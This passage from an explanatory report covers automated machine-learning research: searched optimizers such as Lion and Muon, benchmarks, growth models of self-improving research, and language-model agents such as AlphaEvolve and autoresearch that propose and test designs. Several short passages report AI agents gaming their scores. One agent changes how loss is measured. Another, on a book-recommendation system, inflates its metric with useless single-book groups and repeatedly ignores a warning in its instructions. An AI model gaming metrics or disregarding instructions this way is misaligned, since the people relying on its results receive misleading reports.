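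One possible explanation is that Lion acts as a regularizer, because taking the sign adds noise to the updates. On ImageNet, the vision transformer trained with Lion fitted its training images less closely than the one trained with AdamW, yet it did better on new images. Regularization helps when a network trains on the same examples many times. A large language model trains on most of its text only once, so it has little chance to overfit and would gain much less. This would also explain why Lion's advantage shrank when the training images were strongly distorted, since distortion also reduces overfitting.

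Lion also needs large batches. Its best batch size on ImageNet was 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW. It was 2.5 points ahead of AdamW with 32,000 images per batch, but it probably has no advantage with fewer than 64.

### Muon

Since then, the strongest rival to AdamW has been Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand and published in 2024. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and Muon works on a whole matrix at once, whereas AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately.

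It starts with M, a running average of the gradients for one weight matrix. Mathematicians can break any matrix down into a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

M = UΣVᵀ

Σ holds the singular values, and U and V hold the directions. A few large singular values often dominate. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update, which gives every direction the same strength. Lion does something similar to each individual number, keeping its sign and discarding its size.

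Computing the breakdown exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with matrix multiplications. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give the formula for the standard version. It divides M by its overall size to get X₀, then repeats the following step five times:

Xₖ₊₁ = 3.4445Xₖ − 4.7750(XₖXₖᵀ)Xₖ + 2.0315(XₖXₖᵀ)²Xₖ

This changes each singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. If M has singular values 3 and 0.3, dividing by its overall size gives 0.995 and 0.0995. Five steps then turn these into 0.70 and 0.71, which nearly removes the tenfold difference. The learning rate can compensate for the values not being exactly 1.

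The Lion search could not have found Muon because it had no function for multiplying two matrices. Chen and colleagues had chosen the functions before the search began, and each one either worked on every number separately or summarized a whole array as a single number. They acknowledged that their search space was biased towards optimizers similar to the popular ones. It also lacked the functions needed for Shampoo, a hand-designed 2018 optimizer that uses matrix operations and is the basis of SOAP. The search therefore excluded the family of optimizers that now leads on language models.

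### Independent benchmarks on language models

Papers on new optimizers often report that their optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025, traced many of these claims to badly tuned baselines. Some papers had trained AdamW with settings published for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, improving just the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

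Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 to 520 million weights, using 20 to 160 tokens of training text per weight. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss, then tested the best few on models with 1.2 billion weights. They defined speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

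Lion performed about as well as AdamW. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. Its best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so testing both with the same settings would have been unfair to one of them. Lion uses less memory than AdamW, but on these models it did not reduce the amount of training text needed.

The fastest optimizers all used matrix operations and were typically about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Muon was the best with up to about 80 tokens per weight, while SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, were better with more. The highest speed-up of any optimizer was 1.4, on the smallest model. At 1.2 billion weights, the speed-up of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, and NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW, did equally well. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on benchmark tasks, where it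 averaged 67.0% and AdamW 67.2%. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to these results and predicted that with 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights for a second large benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), and got a different winner. The best optimizers at the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS, were both designed by people. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of gradients to AdamW, and MARS reduces the noise in the gradients. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the benchmarks largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most carefully tuned runs used at most about 100,000 tokens per step, which favours optimizers that average out noise, while Wen and colleagues' runs used at least 400,000.

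The two benchmarks agree more closely on Lion. Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with small batches and much better with larger ones. On a model with 124 million weights, it beat AdamW when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. It lost that advantage at 720 million weights, even with batches of a million tokens. This also fits Google's finding that Lion made no difference to perplexity on its largest dataset.

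### Muon on larger models

The prediction that Muon would lose to AdamW at 7 billion weights has not held up well. It depends on fitting a separate curve for each optimizer, of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) refitted such curves with one training run left out at a time. AdamW's value of A was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different sets of constants fit the small models almost equally well, so predictions for much larger models are unreliable.

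They proposed giving all optimizers the same curve, with N and D each multiplied by a factor that depends on the optimizer. Muon's factor for data was 2.1 in one family of models and 1.4 in another, so it behaved as if it had that many times as much text as AdamW. This method roughly halved the prediction errors on a model with 1.5 billion weights. But it uses one data factor for models of every size, so it can't show whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow.

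Some of the decline seems to come from weight decay rather than from Muon itself. Modern language models contain layers that rescale their inputs, so what the model computes depends on the direction of a weight matrix and hardly at all on its size. An update of length 1 turns a matrix of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but turns a matrix of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Weight decay therefore indirectly controls how fast the model learns by keeping the matrices from growing.

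Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with direct control. Their method, Hyperball, can be added to any optimizer:

Wₜ₊₁ = R · N(Wₜ − ηₜR · N(uₜ))

Here W is the weight matrix, u is the update from the original optimizer, ηₜ is the learning rate, and N rescales a matrix to length 1. R is the length of W at the start of training, and every update keeps W at that length. With Hyperball, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 1.2 billion weights, and the speedup grew with longer training. Ordinary Muon was again only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

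The team then trained a model with 8 billion weights on 159 billion tokens, close to the conditions under which the earlier curves put Muon behind. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so tuning could explain some of the difference.

NVIDIA tested Muon on the largest models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports results for a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for each token, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large, which usually makes training less efficient. Muon scored higher on coding (63.5% to 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% to 84.0%). On a model with 30 billion weights and equal batch sizes, Muon scored higher on mathematics (82.5% to 79.7%) and tied on coding. These results show that Muon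 still has an advantage in large models, but not how big it is, because NVIDIA does not convert them into a speed-up.

Large batches are useful because they let a company spread one training run over more chips. Muon and SOAP trained stably with up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW's results got worse. At least one major developer has switched, training the Chinese language model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. Wen and colleagues describe this as a notable exception to companies' continued use of AdamW.

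All these speed-ups are measured in training text, but Muon's matrix multiplications also make each step slower. When Volkova and colleagues measured running time instead, Muon's factor fell from 2.1 to 1.0, although its factor for model size rose to 1.2. Akhtar and colleagues found an even larger effect in language models with 18 and 34 million weights. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same amount of text, but a higher loss after the same training time. Muon's update took about 60% of the training time, compared with 9% for AdamW's.

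Those models processed only 4,096 tokens per step on a single GPU, with unoptimized code. Orthogonalizing a matrix takes the same time however many tokens are in the batch, so it takes up a much smaller share of each step in a large training run. According to Wen and colleagues, good implementations can keep the extra time per step below 10%. If steps take 10% longer, an optimizer that needs 1.3 times fewer tokens is still about 1.2 times faster, but one that needs 1.1 times fewer tokens saves no time.

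## Why the gains did not compound

The search that found Lion started from the human-designed optimizer AdamW and used an evolutionary method that people had written for AmoebaNet. Automated design had been under way for more than six years, but no earlier machine-made discovery clearly helped to find Lion.

### A formula for growth

Economists describe research that improves its own tools with a formula of this kind:

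growth rate of A = k · A^(s − h)

A is the quality of the tools, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent s measures how strongly better tools speed up research. If s is 1, tools that are twice as good make research twice as fast, and if s is 0, they make no difference. The exponent h measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If h is 1, improving the tools by 1% takes twice as much work once they are twice as good.

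Suppose h is 1 and k is 0.1, so the tools improve at a rate of 10% a year when A = 1. At A = 2 the rate is 0.1 × 2^(s − 1), which depends on s:

| s | Growth rate at A = 1 | Growth rate at A = 2 | Time for A to go from 1 to 2 | Time for A to go from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 5.9 years | 4.1 years |

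Gains compound whenever s is above zero, because each one makes the next faster to find. But progress accelerates only if s is greater than h. In the earlier example, where each halving of the trial time took twice as many trials as the one before, s and h were equal, so every search took 100 days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, traces this kind of model to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The best-known evidence that h is above zero comes from computer chips. Doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to an economic study quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020).

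*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of research to get an h of 1.01 for AI. Its s is 1.40, but this applies to a future in which AI does all the research, so that better AI amounts to more researchers. If people do the research and the new tools don't help them, s is 0.

### Why better networks did not speed up the search

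NASNet's accuracy did almost nothing to improve architecture search itself. NASNet labels photographs, and no step of an architecture search requires labelling photographs well. The search needs trial trainings that finish quickly and a controller that proposes good designs, and a more accurate image classifier helps with neither.

Some searched networks, such as AmoebaNet-D and EfficientNetV2, also trained faster. This helps the next search very little, because each trial trains a new candidate rather than the previous winner. The winner's speed carries over only if the new candidates resemble it. This happened to a small extent, as when EfficientNetV2's search covered variations on EfficientNet, but people decided which features to keep and which to vary.

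A better optimizer has more potential to compound, since it could help train the network in every trial of an architecture search. A search for new optimizers benefits less directly, because each trial must train its network with the candidate optimizer. The previous best optimizer can serve as a starting point for the search, but it cannot be used to train the trial networks.

Architecture search came to need far less compute during these years because people invented the repeated cell, weight sharing and tables of precomputed results. ENAS cut the compute for designing a cell by a factor of 4,000 compared with NASNet. In an appendix to the VeLO paper, Metz and colleagues predicted that the compute needed for meta-training would fall in the same way. Celo2 has since borne out that prediction, again through methods that people devised.

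Speeding up the search 4,000-fold also did surprisingly little to improve the results. The network that ENAS found was slightly worse than NASNet, and the one from DARTS was no better, which suggests that slow search had not been the main obstacle. Weight sharing explains part of the shortfall, because it gave the search less accurate information about each design. The rest is probably due to the search space, where so many designs were nearly equally good that a faster search could find little improvement.

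Tadepalli's model suggests a further limit. In the model, AI can speed up AI research either by doing its existing share of the work more efficiently or by taking over new kinds of work. Architecture search offered at most the first, because NASNet and its successors did not take over the work of designing the search space and checking the results. Suppose people spend 60 days of a 100-day project on those tasks and the search takes the other 40. A search that runs ten times as fast shortens the project to 64 days, and an instantaneous one still leaves 60.

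### Optimizers that train optimizers

Researchers tested for compounding directly only in learned optimizers. A learned optimizer is itself a neural network, so one that trains neural networks can in principle train another learned optimizer. If each generation trained the next one faster, s would be above zero.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, tried to train learned optimizers without using a hand-designed one at any point. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then picked a different trainer at random. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours.

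At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because their trainers were all random too. After several days they performed about as well as Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then trained one another faster and eventually beat Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. The team described the result as a positive feedback loop and one of the first machine-learning systems to accelerate its own learning.

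The feedback did improve the optimizers, but only from useless to somewhat better than tuned Adam, and only on the kinds of task they were trained on. Replacing a random trainer with a competent one helps far more than replacing Adam with something slightly better, so s can be high at the start and low by the time the optimizers match good human designs. The paper also does not compare these optimizers with a group trained by Adam, which might have reached the same point sooner.

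VeLO was a harder test because it started out as a strong optimizer. Metz and colleagues compared the idea to self-hosting compilers. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and since the 1960s programmers have used compilers to build new versions of those same compilers.

On small problems, VeLO did fairly well at training learned optimizers that each specialized in a single task. With gradients from evolution strategies, it matched or beat tuned Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third. With gradients from backpropagation, it matched or beat Adam in all five cases, though training was unstable.

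VeLO did worse as the problems came closer to its own meta-training. On a mixture of tasks with 8×8-pixel images, it trained a simple learned optimizer about as well as tuned Adam did. When it trained an optimizer with VeLO's own two-level design on the same tasks, the training diverged. Averaging over four times as many tasks per step made training much more stable, but VeLO still did worse than Adam.

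Finally, the team repeated the original meta-training on about 4,000 machines, using VeLO instead of Adam. VeLO diverged when it trained a copy of its own design, but it could train an older, simpler design, which kept improving over three days. The resulting optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks but did not get beyond that. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

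The gains could compound only if VeLO was good at training its successor, and that was one of the tasks it did worst. The VeLO paper attributes this to the difference between that task and VeLO's training tasks, in which the only learned optimizers were small. The evidence at full scale is thin, because the runs were too expensive to study carefully and lasted one to three days, compared with four weeks for VeLO's own meta-training. But the failure is consistent with VeLO's trouble with large models and other unfamiliar problems.

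### How much searched designs contributed

Several studies have measured how much the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen. Such gains multiply, so researchers compare their logarithms. If two changes each cut the compute tenfold, together they cut it 100-fold, and each accounts for half of the total on a log scale.

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. The last step came from EfficientNet-B0, a network found by architecture search, which needed 1.8 times less compute than the hand-designed ShuffleNet. That is about 15% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. People devised all the other improvements that Hernandez and Brown considered important, including skip connections and batch normalization, which rescales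 the values inside a network.

Even 15% probably overstates the search's contribution. B0 needs almost three times as many operations per image as that ShuffleNet, but it came out ahead because it matched AlexNet after four passes through the data, while ShuffleNet took about 20. The figures for B0 came from Tan and Le, who apparently used their own training recipe. Hernandez and Brown trained ShuffleNet themselves with standard settings, and they found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule alone often changed their measurements by a factor of two to four. A difference in training could therefore account for the entire factor of 1.8.

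In language models, searched designs contributed even less. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. They attributed about a fifth of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, but their method cannot reliably measure the effect of smaller inventions.

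Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the total from experiments. They trained small models with and without particular changes, then extrapolated to the amount of compute that a typical notable model used in 2023. This accounted for a factor of 3,360:

| Change | Compute saved at the scale of 2023 | Share of the logarithmic gain |
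|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

People designed both of the large changes. Searched designs could have contributed only to the last row, where the clearest candidate is Swish, a component of SwiGLU. Gundlach and colleagues found that new activation functions brought only small improvements, and most of SwiGLU's benefit comes from its gating, which people invented. Searched designs therefore probably account for only a small part of the 12%.

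The reconstruction has weaknesses. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 involve a very long extrapolation. The reconstruction's total also differs from Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data or many small, unmeasured inventions could explain this gap.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it about 15-fold, less than the product of the two factors. SwiGLU is the only model improvement on their list with a well-known origin in automated search.

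Anson Ho now also suspects that data quality accounts for most of the progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, but he considers anything from twofold to 50-fold plausible. This uncertainty affects the estimate of total progress much more than the share that came from automated search, since none of the large contributions researchers have identified came from a search.

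These studies leave out some of what search achieved, because they measure the compute needed for training, while MobileNetV4 and the models made with Puzzle save compute when they run. AI companies also publish little about their best models, so components found by search could be in use without outsiders knowing.

### Why the gains were small

A low s explains why the gains did not build on one another, but not why most of them were small. The best explanation is that the searches varied parts of the design that had little room for improvement. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and even better normalization and better optimizers each reduced it by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so a new component tends to help less in a model that already has the others. In small models, the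 separate effects of all the changes, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

The main problem was that the searches mostly rearranged details of the architecture. Architecture itself did matter. The transformer brought the largest gain of all, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports two architectural changes whose savings grow with the amount of compute. Small components can sometimes be valuable too. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Canon layers reduce the training text that transformers with 8 billion weights need by about 30%. These layers mix information between neighbouring tokens, much as the convolutions from Primer's search do.

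The gains failed to compound partly because people had built the search spaces from parts they already knew. The search that produced Lion could not have found Muon, because it could not multiply matrices. Familiar parts can still lead to a major invention, as when Google's researchers built the transformer around attention, which was then three years old. But giving the search more freedom made good designs harder to find, because nearly all the additional designs were bad, as the Primer and Lion projects both found. Progress was therefore limited both by narrow search spaces and by search methods too weak for wide ones.

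The gap between small proxy tasks and full-scale training made large discoveries especially hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a search that scored candidates on very small models might have rejected the transformer. But the minor improvements to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Small proxies are therefore much better for finding minor improvements than for recognizing a design whose advantage grows with size. Proxies can also favour designs that turn out worse at scale, as with the Evolved Transformer and Lion, whose search overfitted its proxy tasks.

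Small-scale results also mislead human researchers. From 2020, many followed a rule for balancing model size against training text that was wrong, partly because its inventors had worked with small models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

People have also found ways to reduce the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change to the training recipe on a series of increasingly large models. The smaller models get proportionally less data to choose from, so that they face the same shortage as the final one. *Physics of Language Models* used artificial tasks that each test a particular skill. In small models, these tasks revealed several differences between architectures that were later confirmed in models about 80 times larger. Such differences barely showed in ordinary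 training runs of models with 1.3 billion weights. An automated search could use either method, so proxy gaps are a serious but not permanent obstacle.

Weak baselines made some gains look larger than they were. EfficientNet's lead over older networks shrank once researchers retrained those networks with modern recipes, and careful tuning of AdamW removed much of its rivals' advantage. This happened to hand-designed methods too. Over nearly a decade, hundreds of proposed alternatives to Adam were not widely adopted, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, and people had designed most of them. Researchers can use a fair baseline to correct the size of a gain, but not to tell whether a real gain, such as MobileNetV4's speed on phones, will help them find the next one.

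The weakest explanation is that researchers lost interest in search because making models larger worked so well. Scale certainly mattered more. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and training compute began to rise sharply around 2018. Large models also made each full-size trial much more expensive. Patel and Han point out that much of the research on models in those years went into making larger training runs possible, which their measure of efficiency does not capture.

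Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after 2018. If anything, it sped up slightly. Search did not run short of money either, since Google paid for both VeLO's meta-training and the Lion search after the field turned to scale.

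## Language models as the searcher

The older searches either rearranged good parts that people had chosen or, in wider spaces, spent most of their time on useless designs. A language model can search a wider space because it writes ordinary code and was trained on much of the published research. Researchers have recently used such models in the same loop of proposing a design, scoring it and choosing what to try next. The models have found improvements, mostly by combining known ideas in small networks. Few experiments have compared them with older search methods given equal resources.

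### What a language model changes

The search that found the Lion optimizer made one small random change at a time, using a fixed list of functions. A language model can rewrite any part of a training program, and it can make several changes at once that only work together. People no longer have to list the possible designs, though they still decide which files the model may edit and how to score the result.

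The model's proposals also draw on the literature. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, three language models each had to design a network for a fluid-flow problem. All three proposed Fourier neural operators, which people had already developed for such problems. Random changes to an image network would rarely produce one. But this knowledge makes it difficult to tell whether a model worked out an idea or recalled it.

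A classical search gets one score per trial, while a language model can also read error messages and loss curves and investigate them. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) describes an agent called Station that was trying to speed up a training program when it discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings. People had missed this bug for months.

The same freedom lets a model raise its score without improving the design, for example by changing how the program measures the loss. Careful experimenters therefore keep the scoring code out of the model's reach or check the results separately.

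### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search over programs in which Gemini, the company's language model, makes the changes. It works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The software picks a parent program from a database and puts it into a prompt, together with other good programs and their scores.
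3. Gemini replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. A small, fast version of the model makes many proposals, and a larger one contributes better ideas now and then.
4. The software runs the new program on easy tests first and continues to harder ones only if it passes.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps several separate populations so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

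This is much like the search that produced AmoebaNet, except that in the third step an informed edit replaces the random change. To check that evolution still mattered, the researchers had Gemini repeatedly modify the original program without building on earlier successes. The results on two mathematical problems were worse.

In its best-known contribution to AI development, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for choosing the tile size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that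 speeding it up could have saved.

The search had almost no proxy gap because it could time the kernel on the real chips with matrix shapes from real use. It also left the mathematics of training unchanged, so it could not make Gemini learn less well. New architecture designs are much harder to score. The search beat the engineers' earlier hand-written rule, but this does not show that it beat other kinds of search.

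Because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, this gain could in principle help with the next one, but a 1% saving helps very little. The researchers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback from one version to the next took months.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a much simpler system in March 2026. Autoresearch, which Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes, uses a single coding agent and no population of designs:

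1. The agent reads a text file with its goal, the things it must not change, and the conditions for stopping.
2. It edits one file, a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model.
3. The program trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss on validation text.
4. If the loss has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

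In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model. The software vendor Verdent reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The changes therefore also worked on the larger model, though it was still small.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered a part of AutoML. He answered that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and use the internet. Those differences are real, but testing whether they lead to better results for the same money would take an experiment that gives both kinds of search the same computing time.

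Others soon improved on Karpathy's result. In a public project called autoresearch@home, dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same five-minute task. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system beat them all. Scores are in bits per byte, roughly how much information the model still lacks to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. The community's best program scored 0.9372 after Recursive removed some minor cheats, and Recursive's scored 0.9109. Recursive's program also needed about 1.3 times less training time to match the loss from Karpathy's original overnight run.

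Karpathy's program was already well tuned, so Recursive also started its system from a plain transformer trained with AdamW. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. A random search starting from such a simple program would have been very unlikely to improve it that much, as the Primer and Lion projects found. But the language models may have already known many of the necessary tricks, including some that the community had published. Recursive acknowledges this and doesn't claim that its system rediscovered them independently.

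### Larger programs and slower experiments

Autoresearch depends on short trials that use little compute. Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) reports that engineers on Amazon's book-recommendation team tried it for 12 weeks on two production systems. In the system that needed more compute, one trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The score was how often the book a customer bought next was among six recommendations.

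| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Engineers, four weeks of tuning | 3.79 |
| Agent, changing settings only | 3.73 |
| Agent, rewriting the training program | 6.90 |

This is unusually direct evidence for the value of editing code. When the agent could change only settings, as in much of classical AutoML, it did no better than the engineers. The comparison is imperfect because the agent that rewrote the program had help from two others. One checked its code before each run, and the other suggested a new direction when progress stalled. The agent that suggested directions once identified the input data as the problem and proposed describing each book by the books people bought with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three trials.

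In the cheaper system, which sorted books into a hierarchy of groups, the agent raised its score by creating a huge number of groups, many with a single book in them, which made the hierarchy useless. The engineers had to add limits and a second measure. The agent also tried at least six times to train for 100 passes through the data, although its instructions included a warning that this caused overfitting. The Lion search had avoided such repeats automatically.

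In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) went further and gave their system published papers to improve on. Eight agents divide the work of finding a paper's code and data, repairing the code until it reproduces the published result, and then looking for changes that beat that result. One agent's only job is to reject invalid gains, such as those from leaked test data or an altered scoring method.

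AutoSOTA improved on the methods of 105 papers from leading AI conferences by almost 10% on average, spending about five hours on each paper. Some changes affected the architecture or the algorithm, not just the settings. The researchers chose papers with usable code and experiments that needed little compute, so the result may not extend to large models. The average also combines many different measures. Better training alone can often beat a published result, as it did for ResNet-50, so a fair test of AutoSOTA's ideas would compare its results with those of an ordinary tuning program given the same five hours per paper.

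### New searches for architectures

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper from a Chinese team, presented ASI-ARCH, a system that used language models to search for architectures. One part of the system proposed new forms of linear attention, another wrote and trained them, and a third analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments, mostly on very small language models, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. The team reported 106 designs that beat the human baseline and called the steady growth of that number with computing time a scaling law for scientific discovery.

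Critics found the title overblown, and the law is weaker than it sounds. About one experiment in 17 produced a design that counted as a success. Any method with a constant success rate, including random sampling, will produce ten times as many successes from ten times as many trials. The count doesn't measure whether the best design keeps improving. Many of the 106 designs also varied the same few ideas, and the largest test models had only a few hundred million weights.

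*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* offers a much better comparison with the older methods. In its system, AgentNAS, a language model first designs and tests up to 160 networks and their training settings. The model then splits its best network into parts and writes several alternatives for each. A classical method, usually regularized evolution, searches combinations of these parts for up to 160 more trials. The complete system beat every published rival on 11 of 17 small tasks.

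The researchers also tested the stages separately. The table gives error rates in percent for the five tasks that all three methods finished. The two classical searches started from a standard hand-designed network.

| Task | Earlier evolutionary search, 500 trials | Classical search in a space written by the model, 160 trials | Language model alone, 160 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 66.37 | 53.51 | 45.08 |
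| Hand gestures | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.35 |
| Identifying languages | 3.16 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| Tiled photographs | 39.35 | 21.99 | 11.20 |
| Results of chess games | 39.69 | 40.19 | 33.84 |

The language model did best on four of the five tasks, with no more trials than either classical search. Its choice of training settings explains only part of this. On tiled photographs, it cut the error from 69.64% to 57.23% when it could tune the settings but had to keep its first network, and to 11.20% when it could also redesign the network.

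The model's progress soon levelled off, however, and over ten repetitions the classical search then improved results significantly on three of six tasks. Random search did about as well as evolution at that stage, which suggests that the model's main contribution was the search space. On tiled photographs, 160 random designs from the model's space led to an error of 11.28%, while 1,000 from a broad space written by people led to 69.10%. Part of the difference arises because the model's space contains only variations on a network the model had already found to be good. Even so, the language model designed a search space for each new task, a job that people had done for NASNet and its successors.

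These networks all had to train on a single GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage holds at larger scale.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which design a language model should develop next. The system keeps every network in a family tree and judges each branch by its best members. For example, if a branch contains four networks with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, its overall average is 0.55, but its better half averages 0.85. Using the average of the better half favors a branch that keeps producing good designs, even if many of its experiments fail. In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, this method worked better than asking the model for designs directly or always continuing from the best of the latest few designs.

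The search started without a given network or a hand-written search space, and its networks averaged 2.05% error on CIFAR-10. That beats DARTS, but one of Yang and colleagues' random designs had already done better with a good training recipe, so low error on this dataset is still weak evidence of a good search.

### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent for ten weeks as it tested about 100 ideas one after another, using roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. They deliberately gave the agent an unfamiliar task. It had to improve a vision transformer whose attention compares channels with one another instead of parts of the image, so the usual tricks might not work.

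Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. Almost 80% of the gain came from the first change the agent kept, adding a feed-forward module to each layer. Ordinary transformers have had that module since 2017, so most of the improvement came from fixing a weak starting point.

After 13 ideas, progress nearly stopped. Only 6 of the next 29 helped, by 0.17 points on average. The researchers then gave the agent access to the literature and more freedom to change the code. The share of its ideas that involved changing code rose from 5% to 76%, and progress resumed, though more slowly than at the start. Because both changes came at once, it is unclear which helped more. According to Safdar and Saadeldin, the agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing new ones.

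Results from small tasks again proved unreliable on larger ones. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but helped a larger network on CIFAR-100. The effects of two other settings also reversed. The agent didn't recheck these settings until a person told it to.

On ImageNet, the agent tried 18 ideas and kept two, which raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The improved network also had 20% more weights, so the gain of 0.26 points may come partly from its size. EfficientNet-B1 had already reached higher accuracy in 2019 with less than a third as many weights, though without the restriction on attention.

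The workflow explains some of the agent's caution. Like autoresearch, it kept a change only if the score improved immediately, which rules out any series of changes that lowers the score before raising it. In its notes, the agent repeatedly called for a completely different approach, but its next proposal was usually another small variation. An evolutionary search with a population of designs partly avoids this problem because it doesn't always build on the current best one. The study didn't compare the agent with such a search, and it followed only one agent on one problem.

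### Rules for reinforcement learning

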